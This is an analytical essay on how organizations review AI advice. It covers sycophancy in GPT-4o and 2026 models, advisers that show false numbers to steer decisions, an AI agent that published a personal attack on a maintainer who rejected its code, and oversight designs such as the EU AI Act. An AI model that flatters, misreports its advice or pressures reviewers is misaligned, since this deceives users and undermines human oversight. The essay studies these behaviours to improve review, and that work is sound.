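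Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company's teams prioritize reports to maintainers by how severe the flaws are and how many reports the maintainers already have. Neither rule is political, but severity depends on who judges it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws critical or high, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. Claude may exaggerate severity, but maintainers also have a reason to choose lower ratings, because a minor flaw is less embarrassing and less urgent.

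The delay may not yet have done much damage. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 published flaws that it could credit to Anthropic, and found evidence of attacks using only two of them. These counts leave out attacks nobody has noticed and the thousands of flaws that Anthropic has not published.

### Fixes that people want to accept

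The post *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six projects. A ready-made fix can save a maintainer even more work than a checked report.

An AI-written fix may also be wrong. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Bressers (2026) interviews a researcher who tested AI-written security fixes and found that half did not work. A maintainer who accepts a broken fix without testing it will close the report and leave the flaw open. That can be worse than ignoring the report, because nobody has a reason to look at the problem again. The failure rate does not show how many bad fixes maintainers accept, but it does show how much security depends on their checks.

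Klarna, a payments company, adopted a welcome plan that later disappointed. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reports that Klarna publicized its AI chatbot as able to do the work of hundreds of customer-service agents. Klarna later brought human workers back, saying that speed was not enough without empathy and good service. The prospect of savings probably made the plan easier to accept, although Klarna may also have honestly misjudged quality. AI developers make similar mistakes with their own products, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it released a chatbot update that flattered users too much.

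### Assurance that covers too little

The security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Cornelißen points out that this figure covers only about 17% of all the findings. A maintainer can infer little from it about a report that Anthropic sent without an outside check. Anthropic labels those reports as possibly containing false alarms, so the danger is that readers could easily apply the figure to them anyway and be wrongly reassured.

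According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, published 34 reports from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for projects that agree to receive unchecked findings. They rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. A maintainer who expected 94% of the reports to be right would have found that only six of the 25 assessed were. Radare2's much better result came from the same service, so a high success rate in one project doesn't guarantee one in another.

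The two measures also count different things. The firms' 94.2% includes duplicates of known bugs and real bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix, while a maintainer may reject a report because the bug poses no security risk in practice. In its criticism, VulnCheck noted that Anthropic's public record had gained 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes between September 8 and November 2. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck used a narrower count, which gives 217 fixes in total instead of 629. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells data on software flaws.

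### Review capacity at AI developers

Companies that build AI systems face a similar shortage of reviewers. Fiona Fung, an engineering director at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slows her team down anymore. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports that verification, code review and security have become the bottlenecks.

The same thing has happened at other software firms. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report on a study of more than 700 of them. After firms adopted AI coding agents, they produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests (proposed changes that somebody must review). The share of workers who did reviews rose by 14%. If the workforce stayed the same size, each reviewer had about 8% more pull requests to review. The time from submission to acceptance rose by 49%, and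 the number of features the firms finished did not change significantly.

These reviewers left 35% more comments per pull request, and the share of pull requests in which they asked for changes nearly doubled, so they were not simply approving everything to keep up. AI tools wrote fewer than a quarter of the review comments, even though 80% of the firms used them for some reviews. The results suggest that people were still catching problems, but that it took more of their time.

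Other data show an even larger gap between writing and releasing code. Hyrax's *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026) describes Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang's study of more than 100,000 developers. AI agents produced 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases, or about seven times as much code per release. Much of that code may be tests or code that developers later discard, so the figure may overstate the extra work for reviewers.

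AI developers still rely on people for many of these decisions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) says that parts of its AI research are becoming automated, but people remain involved and the research as a whole has not sped up significantly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models.

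The decisions still left to people are also the ones in which they have the most at stake. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people choose the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. A team that follows advice to pause could miss its launch date and lose customers who might never come back, whereas a team that follows advice to deploy would see months of work released. These figures show how much now passes through a small number of people, but they don't show that such interests have swayed anyone's judgment at OpenAI or Google.

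### Why a shortage of attention may strengthen politics

When reviewers have less time, they may rely more on social cues, such as who supports a proposal or whether colleagues already like it. This is an inference from how people combine uncertain evidence, since none of these studies measured it. Let *t* be the minutes a reviewer spends checking a proposal, and let *m* be the number of minutes of checking that would be as informative as the reviewer's first impression. If each minute adds the same amount of independent information, the check should get a weight of

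*t*/(*t* + *m*)

and the first impression should get the rest. Suppose that the impression is worth ten minutes of checking. With 30 minutes for the check, the impression gets 25% of the weight. With five minutes, it gets 67%, even though the reviewer is no more political than before.

Relying on an impression is reasonable if it is a good guide to whether a proposal is correct. A proposal from an engineer with an excellent record probably deserves less scrutiny than one from a stranger. Relying on an impression does harm when the reviewer overestimates how well it predicts correctness, for example because the engineer is also a friend.

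Social cues have even more influence when reviewers cannot read everything, because someone has to choose what to read before knowing what it contains. If reviewers can check only one finding in six, the order of the list determines which ones they check. Severity ratings are less useful for ordering the list when nine findings in ten carry one of the top two ratings, so people may turn to other signals.

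Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes how the company decides whether to scan a project. It considers how many people have starred or copied the project, along with its age, usage and importance to security. Popularity is partly a social cue, but it also helps to identify software whose failure would hurt many people. It can miss an obscure component that popular programs depend on, which is presumably why Anthropic uses a separate score for how critical a project is.

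### The case for friction

Political resistance may still make organizations safer overall. It slows bad advice as well as good, and most organizations can survive a late improvement more easily than a disastrous change. An AI system that is mistaken, or that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could do great damage if it could act on every proposal immediately. If several departments must agree first, each proposal needs approval from people with different information and reasons to object. The delay also gives them time to notice early signs of trouble.

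Managers' defense of their turf is particularly useful against an AI system that tries to gain control, because most decisions it might take over already belong to somebody. A warehouse manager may not understand how the system works, but will notice a recommendation to give it authority over the region's budget. The manager can refuse without suspecting anything about the system's goals.

Resistance can also bring in knowledge that the AI lacks. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes how Google engineers asked an AI system to speed up one of the company's software frameworks. On its first attempt, the system found real improvements but subtly changed a public data format and ran only 216 tests. The engineers gave it their team's written guidelines and let it try again for 11 hours. It then ran all 16,892 tests and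 proposed six changes. Reviewers rejected four and accepted two, one of which cut the time to prepare long sessions by about 40%.

Although the engineers had strong reasons to want the demonstration to succeed, they turned down most of the system's proposals, even ones that had passed thousands of tests. But their experience suggests that people can write down some of their local knowledge, so a team does not always have to depend on somebody objecting at the right moment.

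Qi and Wang offer a theoretical reason to prefer too much doubt about AI to too little. In their model, a worker divides limited time between projects done with AI. When the AI improves, a worker who overrates it can end up worse off than before, while one who underrates it misses some of the improvement. Suppose, with invented figures, that a worker finishes ten projects a week and nine succeed. After the AI improves, a worker who judges it correctly might spend slightly less time on each project and finish 12, of which 11 succeed. A worker who overrates it might rush through 20, of which only eight succeed. A worker who underrates it might keep working as before and average 9.5 successes.

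### Dangerous proposals and unpopular ones

The argument for friction is strongest when the dangerous proposals are also unpopular. Vetoes from several departments add much less protection when the departments all like the same wrong proposals. Suppose three departments must approve every proposal, and each likes half of the wrong ones. Each approves 90% of the wrong proposals it likes and 10% of those it dislikes. If their preferences are unrelated, 12.5% of the wrong proposals get past all three. If they all like the same half, 36.5% get through, and nearly all of those are proposals the departments like.

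An organization gains more from spreading veto power across departments when those departments want different things. A plan to move ordering from one warehouse to another would please one manager and anger the other, who would look hard for faults. A plan to stop an expensive food-safety test might please everyone with a veto, and then no one would have that motive to look for faults.

The same could happen at an AI developer. An AI system reviewing test results might recommend delaying a model's release by three weeks because the model may be hiding its mistakes. The research, product and finance teams would all prefer not to wait. Another system might propose replacing a slow safety test with a faster one that misses some dangerous behavior, and all three teams would welcome the time saved. Political friction would tend to block the delay but not the switch to the weaker test.

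Turf protection has a similar gap. People defend decisions that bring them influence, but they may gladly hand over tedious work, such as sorting bug reports or reading test logs. That work is often how an organization finds out that something has gone wrong. An AI system could take over much of it without anybody feeling they had lost control.

Qi and Wang's comparison also changes when the AI's advice is a warning. In their model, underrating the AI only slows an improvement. But if an AI system finds a flaw that attackers are about to exploit, a slow response can allow the harm the warning was meant to prevent. A veto keeps the current arrangement in place, so it offers little safety when that arrangement is the source of the danger.

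Friction can still be worth having. The political reviewer in the earlier example blocked 210 wrong recommendations, but also rejected 40 of the 50 serious warnings and 310 other correct recommendations. Ignoring the other correct recommendations, this review is better for safety than no review if missing a serious warning does less than about five times as much harm as carrying out a wrong recommendation. But missing a contaminated batch of food could easily do more than five times as much harm as ordering the wrong amount of yogurt.

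## AI systems that learn what gets accepted

Political friction protects an organization less once an AI system learns which proposals people accept, because the system will then make fewer unpopular ones. Rewarding acceptance during the system's training or use is enough to cause this, even if the system does not understand office politics.

Chatbot developers usually collect people's ratings of answers and train the model to give more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly. People sometimes prefer a pleasing answer to a correct one, so the model can develop *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it isn't true.

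A vendor can produce a similar result without retraining a model. It might give two versions of a forecasting system to different customers and keep the one whose advice managers accept more often. After several trials, the product could closely fit managers' preferences even if nobody at the vendor intended it. A user can also ask for agreeable advice. The head of logistics, tired of seeing proposals rejected, might tell the system to suggest only changes that the warehouse managers would accept. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, can keep notes on which of its proposals were accepted and read them before making the next one.

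### Advice for people who follow only some of it

Taking people's likely response into account can be sensible. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Julien Grand-Clément and Jean Pauphilet show that a plan that would work best if people followed it fully can do worse than current practice if they follow only part of it.

For example, a warehouse might earn $100 a day on yogurt from its usual supplier. A cheaper supplier's yogurt spoils sooner. If the manager buys it and cuts the price after two days, the warehouse earns $110, but if the manager buys it and forgets to cut the price, the warehouse earns only $10. The manager follows each piece of advice 80% of the time and otherwise does what they have always done. If the system recommends the cheaper supplier and the price cut, the results are as follows:

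| What the manager does | Chance | Daily earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the usual supplier | 20% | $100 |
| Switches and cuts the price | 64% | $110 |
| Switches but keeps the full price | 16% | $10 |

The average is $92, so the system would do better to recommend the usual supplier, even though switching and cutting the price is the better decision. Recommending the switch is worthwhile only if the manager follows each piece of advice more than 90% of the time.

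Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe what people actually do as a mixture:

*θ* × (recommended practice) + (1 − *θ*) × (usual practice)

where *θ* is the share of advice that people follow. They prove that the loss from ignoring this can be as large as one likes, depending on the problem. Following only some of the advice can also help. If both the advice and the usual practice have faults, the mixture sometimes beats either.

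However, readers learn less from the adjusted advice. A manager who reads "keep the usual supplier" cannot tell whether the system rates that supplier higher or predicts that the manager will forget the price cut. The director cannot tell either, and so never learns that a reminder on the third morning might be worth $10 a day.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet aim to improve results rather than acceptance, and their basic model assumes that the adherence level *θ* is the same whatever the system recommends. They contrast this with a study by Sun and colleagues at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where warehouse packers often rejected the box size that an algorithm recommended. The researchers changed the recommendation for orders that packers had more than a 50% chance of overruling. Overrides fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. Some packers had overruled the algorithm because they knew that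 certain items fold or compress, which it did not account for. But others may have picked a larger box to save themselves effort. Matching the recommendations to that preference would raise the acceptance rate but make the company pay for more cardboard.

An adviser can show a false number to get the decision it considers best. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser that knows how people will combine its advice with other opinions. For example, the buyer plans to order 400 crates of yogurt, but the forecasting system calculates that 250 is best. If the buyer averages the two numbers, showing 250 leads to an order of 325, so the system must show 100 to get an order of 250. If the buyer also consults a personal chatbot that suggests 300, and gives all three numbers equal weight, the system must show 50.

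Liu and Sinchaisri tested a rough correction for a chatbot's error on 69 people who made forecasts about city services. The correction lowered their average error. But a new buyer who trusted the forecasting system completely would order 50 crates and run out of yogurt. The method also works for any target the adviser chooses, including one that serves the adviser's owner instead of the buyer.

### The 1,000 recommendations after adaptation

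The table below extends the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations to a system that goes beyond such corrections and makes its advice more welcome in general. The political reviewer's habits stay the same, but 90% of the recommendations are welcome instead of half. In the last column, the system has also given up some correctness to reach 90%.

| | Original advice | 90% welcome, equally correct | 90% welcome, less correct |
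|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations made | 700 | 700 | 600 |
| Recommendations accepted | 440 (44%) | 656 (66%) | 628 (63%) |
| Correct ones implemented | 350 | 518 | 444 |
| Wrong ones implemented | 90 | 138 | 184 |
| Share of implemented advice that is correct | 79.5% | 79.0% | 70.7% |

If the advice is as accurate as before, the organization accepts 168 more correct recommendations and 48 more wrong ones, which many organizations would consider a good trade-off. If the number of correct recommendations falls to 600, it accepts 94 more of each than it did originally. Acceptance is still far above 44%, so a manager who judged the system by how much of its advice people use would think it had improved.

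The impartial reviewer's acceptance rate would give a better signal. That reviewer would accept only 420 of the less correct recommendations, down from 440.

What a system learns from acceptance therefore depends on the reviewer. The political reviewer accepts 50% of wrong but welcome recommendations and only 20% of correct but unwelcome ones. A system rewarded for each acceptance would gain by replacing correct but unwelcome recommendations with wrong but welcome ones. With the impartial reviewer, it could raise its acceptance rate only by being right more often. A real reviewer might grow suspicious of a system that never proposed anything unwelcome, and check its advice more carefully than is assumed here.

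### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how users' approval influenced both how the company trained an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and its decision to release the update. OpenAI says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers on several measures, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had been limiting sycophancy.

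The update then passed its review. The standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no test for it at that stage. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users. It completed the rollout on April 25 and began to withdraw the update three days later.

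The user trial could not serve as an independent check because it measured much the same thing as the new training score. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will also do well in a trial that counts them. The testers provided a separate source of information, but the decision went against them.

This doesn't show that the decision was political. The testers' unease was vague, and a reasonable manager might have trusted the numbers. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone stood to gain from releasing on time. Still, acting on the testers' warning would have meant withholding an update that users liked, on evidence that nobody could measure.

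OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The same problem would arise in a warehouse, where a system can record within seconds that a manager accepted its advice, but it may take months to find out whether the advice was good.

### Sycophancy in 2026 models

More recent models still give way to persistent users. For *SPINE* (2026), Tang, Wei and colleagues had an AI system play a mistaken user who would not back down. It argued with each model for up to 25 turns, tailoring each objection to the model's last answer. The opening question assumed something false in 100 conversations and a stereotype in another 100. The table shows how often each model "collapsed", which usually meant asserting the user's claim as its own view, without conditions.

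| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model did not give the correct position at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the answers, including its own, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with its judgment on 88.

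In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect waiting cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but on turn 12 it agreed with the user. Its written reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the answer contained no correction. Among the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analyzed. Like the manager who reads "keep the usual supplier", the user in such a conversation gets advice that leaves out something the system has worked out.

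Even the best of these models often gave way when the simulated user argued for 25 turns, though few managers would argue with a computer for that long. The test also can't establish whether training on approval is the cause. Tang and colleagues compared versions of a small open model, Olmo 3. The version without assistant training collapsed on 8% of the stereotype questions, while two trained versions collapsed on 44% and 62%. But the untrained version mostly repeated itself instead of engaging with the user, so its low figure is weak evidence of honesty.

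Sycophancy seems less common in ordinary use, though it varies by subject. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study in which an automatic classifier found it in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% when the subject was relationships and 38% when it was spirituality. Advice on these subjects can seldom be clearly tested, so the user's reaction may be the main guide to whether it was right. Many large decisions in organizations, such as whether to merge two departments, are also hard to test.

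No single score covers all of this behavior. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) notes that one benchmark ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested and another ranked Gemini as the least. The first measured whether a model abandons facts when a user objects, and the second measured things like whether it approves of the user's conduct. A company that chose a model based on one ranking could still get the other kind of sycophancy.

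Warning people that they are dealing with an AI may not do much to protect them from its flattery. The Decoder reports that in research by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, people who knew that an answer came from an AI and trusted it less were just as susceptible.

### Asking the system to justify itself

A reviewer who doubts a recommendation will often ask the system to defend it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees did this with GPT-4 while choosing which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers, including Katherine Kellogg, who had also studied the tools at Duke, logged all 4,339 of the employees' prompts.

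When the consultants questioned an answer, GPT-4 tended to produce more statistics to support it. If they persisted, its replies added apologies, compliments and promises of transparency but kept the same conclusion. After further questions, the replies used a wider mix of claims to expertise, logical argument and the word "we". According to Walsh, this happened even when the answer was wrong.

GPT-4 held its position in these replies, so they look like the opposite of what Tang and colleagues found. But both kinds of reply could earn approval, because a user with a firm opinion wants agreement, while an unsure user may be happy with reassurance. Hila Lifshitz, another of the researchers, says that the logic of such systems is "designed for adoption and stickiness", but the logs record only what GPT-4 wrote, not which part of its training produced it. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

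When the consultants challenged an answer, the system gave them a stronger case for it whether or not the answer was right, so they could learn little from the strength of the case. Defending a correct answer is reasonable, and a good human analyst would also bring more evidence when challenged. But a reviewer can spend an hour questioning the system and honestly report having checked its advice, even though all the new information came from the system itself.

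### The agent that attacked a reviewer

In February 2026 an AI agent publicly pressured a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The agent, MJ Rathbun, had submitted a change to matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. By its own measurements, the change made one operation 36% faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project required a human who understood the code to be involved in any new contribution, as he explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

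The agent then searched through Shambaugh's past contributions and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, and of hypocrisy for having contributed a 25% speedup of his own. It posted a link to the blog post under the rejected request. The agent's log of the episode, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists lessons including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". Its next steps included watching for Shambaugh's reaction and perhaps appealing to the other maintainers.

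Whether the agent acted alone is uncertain. Shambaugh found that it had worked for 59 hours without a break and published the post eight hours in, which suggests that no one steered it continuously. Its anonymous operator later came forward and denied ordering the post or reading it in advance, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. But the operator had given the agent a personality file that called it a "scientific programming God" and told it "Don't stand down". In an interview for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026), Shambaugh called the operator's account "more probable than not".

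The agent made rejecting its code less appealing by blaming the person who had rejected it, and did nothing to make the code itself more welcome. An attack like this can change how willing people are to accept a proposal, even when the proposal stays the same.

The attack failed, and the rejection was probably correct. Willison (2026) notes that the task was labeled "Good first issue", which software projects use for jobs that suit newcomers. Shambaugh had told the agent that it was for human contributors. If the project was keeping the task to train people, a faster solution from an agent would not have served that goal.

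Shambaugh also knew how such agents worked and had time to publish a reply. Another volunteer might have accepted the code to avoid the trouble, especially since Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of commenters on the dispute sided with the agent.

One incident cannot show that agents generally learn to do this, and this agent later apologized. But an agent can learn from its successes without retraining. According to its personality file, MJ Rathbun's files were its memory and it should update them. If an attack had worked and the agent had recorded that in its files, it would have started its next dispute with a record of the method.

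### Tact and content

Good human advisers also think about how their advice will sound. The Duke nurses who chose a quiet moment to telephone a doctor were being considerate, and few people would want an AI system to be ruder than they were. It is reasonable for an AI system to adapt its wording, as long as it doesn't change the content of its advice, which includes the recommended action, the evidence, the urgency and the stated confidence.

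If the forecasting system finds that a batch of chilled food is contaminated, it could tactfully thank the manager for reporting the faulty refrigerator before saying that the batch must be destroyed today. It could also suggest selling the batch quickly at a discount, which the manager might prefer.

Both approaches would raise the acceptance rate, but they have very different effects on the 50 serious warnings in the earlier example, of which the political reviewer accepted 10. If better wording made 45 of them welcome, the reviewer would accept 37. If the system instead replaced those 45 with something milder that left the danger in place, the reviewer would see only five serious warnings and accept one.

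Some evidence suggests that developers can make a model tactful without making it flatter users. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment that separated validating language from one-sided facts. The validation mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while the one-sided facts mainly made their opinions more extreme. They also cite work in which researchers could increase or decrease a model's praise without changing how often it agreed with the user. But in other research they review, training models to sound warmer also made them substantially more sycophantic.

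It is sometimes unclear whether a change in wording also changes the content. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, who broadly agreed that flattery and selective framing of a user's opinions count as sycophancy but were divided about softened feedback. Softening can remove information. If a batch needs urgent attention, "You may want to look at this batch when you have a moment" contains no false statement, but it leaves out the urgency, so a manager who reads it will not hurry.

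Making advice more tactful without changing its substance also makes wrong advice easier to accept. When the system made 90% of its advice welcome and kept all 700 correct recommendations, the organization implemented 48 more wrong ones. It gained 3.5 correct recommendations for each additional wrong one. If only 500 of the 1,000 recommendations had been correct, the same improvement in tone would have added only 1.5 correct recommendations for each additional wrong one.

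## Designing review that selects for correctness

As AI systems learn to make their advice welcome, more depends on whether reviewers can still tell when it is wrong. The European Union's *Article 14*, the provision on human oversight in its AI Act, is a prominent attempt to guarantee this by law. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

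- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely.

According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 26 requires organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards that suppliers need were late. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by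 August 2, 2030. The European Commission has also withdrawn a proposed law on liability for AI. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* concludes that until late 2027, contracts will mostly determine whether a human reviewer can really step in.

### What oversight rules assume

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that they all assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that most people cannot. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

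The usual remedies have not worked well. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. In other studies, explanations increased people's trust in an algorithm even when it was wrong.

Green also objects that oversight rules protect the people who chose the algorithm. Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, and their chief blamed a sloppy investigation. The chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

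Green may be too pessimistic about some reviewers. The hotline workers in Allegheny County, whom Green mentions as an exception, used information from outside the tool to catch many wrong scores. Giving other reviewers their own source of information may help more than telling them to be careful.

Reviewers must also be willing to use what they know. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four things an effective overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and "fitting intentions", meaning that the person wants to reduce the risks. Article 14 deals mainly with power and knowledge. It has no direct equivalent of fitting intentions and does not mention what reviewers stand to gain or lose. A warehouse manager could fully understand the forecasting system, have full authority to override it, and still reject the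 central desk to keep control of ordering.

An organization can choose who reviews a recommendation and what they are rewarded for. *On the Quest* gives the example of a hiring manager who must both find strong candidates and guard against unfairness. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to interview candidates who look weaker. Giving the fairness check to someone else would remove the manager's conflict.

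Some official guidance could make political selection worse. According to Green, several documents treat a decision as automated if the human reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. A reviewer can meet that standard by overriding more advice, and would probably start with the advice they like least.

Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law may exempt certain uses, such as policing or border control. How much a second reviewer adds depends partly on their interests. The table shows how many of the welcome recommendations that the political reviewer accepted in the earlier example would also get past a second reviewer, assuming that the two make their mistakes independently.

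| Second reviewer | Correct ones approved | Wrong ones approved | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 280 | 75 | 79% |
| Has the same interests | 224 | About 38 | 86% |
| Has opposite interests | 56 | About 8 | 88% |

The opposed reviewer stops nearly all wrong advice, but also most correct advice. That may be worthwhile when a mistake could send an innocent person to jail. For ordinary decisions, the company might do better to ask the opposed department to point out faults but not give it a veto.

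### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first tends to notice the evidence that fits it. Asking reviewers to record their own answer first avoids this, and makes agreement with the AI more informative. If a reviewer is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question and the AI 80%, with independent mistakes, they will agree in 62% of cases, and about 90% of those shared answers will be right. In the other 38%, the AI will be right only 63% of the time, so those cases deserve a closer look. A reviewer who saw the AI's answer first and went along with it would not have revealed which cases these were.

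Green cites two studies in which people made better decisions with algorithms when they first made their own judgment, and says the method is promising but needs more testing. *On the Quest* reports that making people think about a case before they see the AI's answer partly counters that answer's influence, but also makes them less willing to accept the system.

The method also records every time a reviewer changes their mind. The specialist in Almog's experiment saw a similar record, and workers who knew this used the AI less and were less accurate. A buyer who has entered 400 crates may therefore defend that figure against the system's 250. Other buyers might protect themselves with a vague first answer, such as "between 200 and 450", or try to guess what the system will recommend. A company that wants honest first answers should probably not show those answers to the buyers' managers.

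### Scoring correctness separately

On most review forms, the reviewer can only accept or reject the recommendation, so a rejection doesn't show the reason for it. An organization could instead have one person estimate the chance that the action would serve its goal, and another decide whether to carry it out. The second person may consider cost, workload or likely opposition. The warehouse director could then write that the central desk is 80% likely to cut waste, but that the company will not adopt it because two experienced managers would leave. That may be a sensible decision, and the board can see that it means giving up a likely reduction in waste.

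World Health Organization panels separate such judgments when they write medical guidelines, but there is little direct evidence on how well the method works for AI advice. *In Artificial Intelligence (AI) We (Dis)Trust?*, the airline case study, describes two related practices. In "mindful evaluation", staff critically assess when the AI's output fits their own expertise, and "proactive safeguarding" keeps the system in line with operational realities. These practices helped the airline manage conflicting demands, but that doesn't show that its decisions became more correct.

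Reviewers can defeat separate scoring by marking down unwelcome advice. A director who dislikes the central desk, for example, could score it as only 40% likely to work. One safeguard is to have someone with no stake in the decision give the score before anyone discusses it. Another is to compare scores with results. If welcome proposals that scored 60% succeed 60% of the time, while unwelcome ones with the same score succeed 75% of the time, the scorers are probably underrating unwelcome advice.

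### Written reasons and peer comparison

Evidence that social pressure can improve professional decisions comes from a trial of antibiotic prescribing, which did not involve AI. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and other infections that antibiotics do not cure. In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2016, Meeker and colleagues randomly assigned 47 medical practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive none, some or all of three measures:

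- *Accountable justification* asked clinicians to write down why they were prescribing an antibiotic. Other clinicians could read the reason in the patient's record. If the clinician left it blank, the record would show "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given", according to a description of the same method in *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours*. A clinician who canceled the prescription did not have to write anything.
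- *Peer comparison* was a monthly email that told clinicians their rate of inappropriate prescribing and whether they were a "top performer".
- *Suggested alternatives* showed clinicians other treatments they could order.

The table shows how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics when they should not have.

| Measure | At the start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with the control group |
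|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (not statistically significant) |

Both measures that relied on clinicians' concern for their reputation had a clear effect. But prescribing also fell by 11 points in the control group, so anyone who looked only at the practices that used these measures would have greatly overestimated their benefit. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, an earlier pilot, also reported a large fall in inappropriate prescribing, from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but found no significant link with any of the three measures. All the clinicians had completed a training module beforehand, and knowing that researchers were counting their prescriptions may also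 have made them more careful.

The benefits of written reasons faded once clinicians no longer had to give them. Hedt and Gersema report that in the year after the trial ended, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% among clinicians who had been required to give written reasons, and from 4.8% to 6.3% among those who had received emails comparing them with their peers. In the control group it fell from 14% to 12%. The advantage over the control group shrank from about eight percentage points to two for written reasons, and from nine to six for peer comparison. The researchers suggested that the emails may have led clinicians to see careful prescribing as part of who they were.

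Meeker and colleagues could safely push clinicians in one direction because guidelines had established that these patients did not need antibiotics. An AI recommendation, however, may be wrong. If reviewers must justify only their overrides, accepting becomes the easier choice whether the advice is good or bad, which lowers the threshold *T* in the acceptance rule. Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for some overrides, and Green lists this as a practice that researchers still need to evaluate.

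Asking reviewers for reasons when they accept AI advice, as well as when they reject it, would remove this tilt toward acceptance. To save time, the software could request a reason for every override of a serious warning and for a random tenth of all other decisions, whether the reviewer accepted or rejected the advice. Peer comparisons should rank reviewers by how often their decisions turn out to be right, because emails praising those who accepted the most AI advice would work like a quota.

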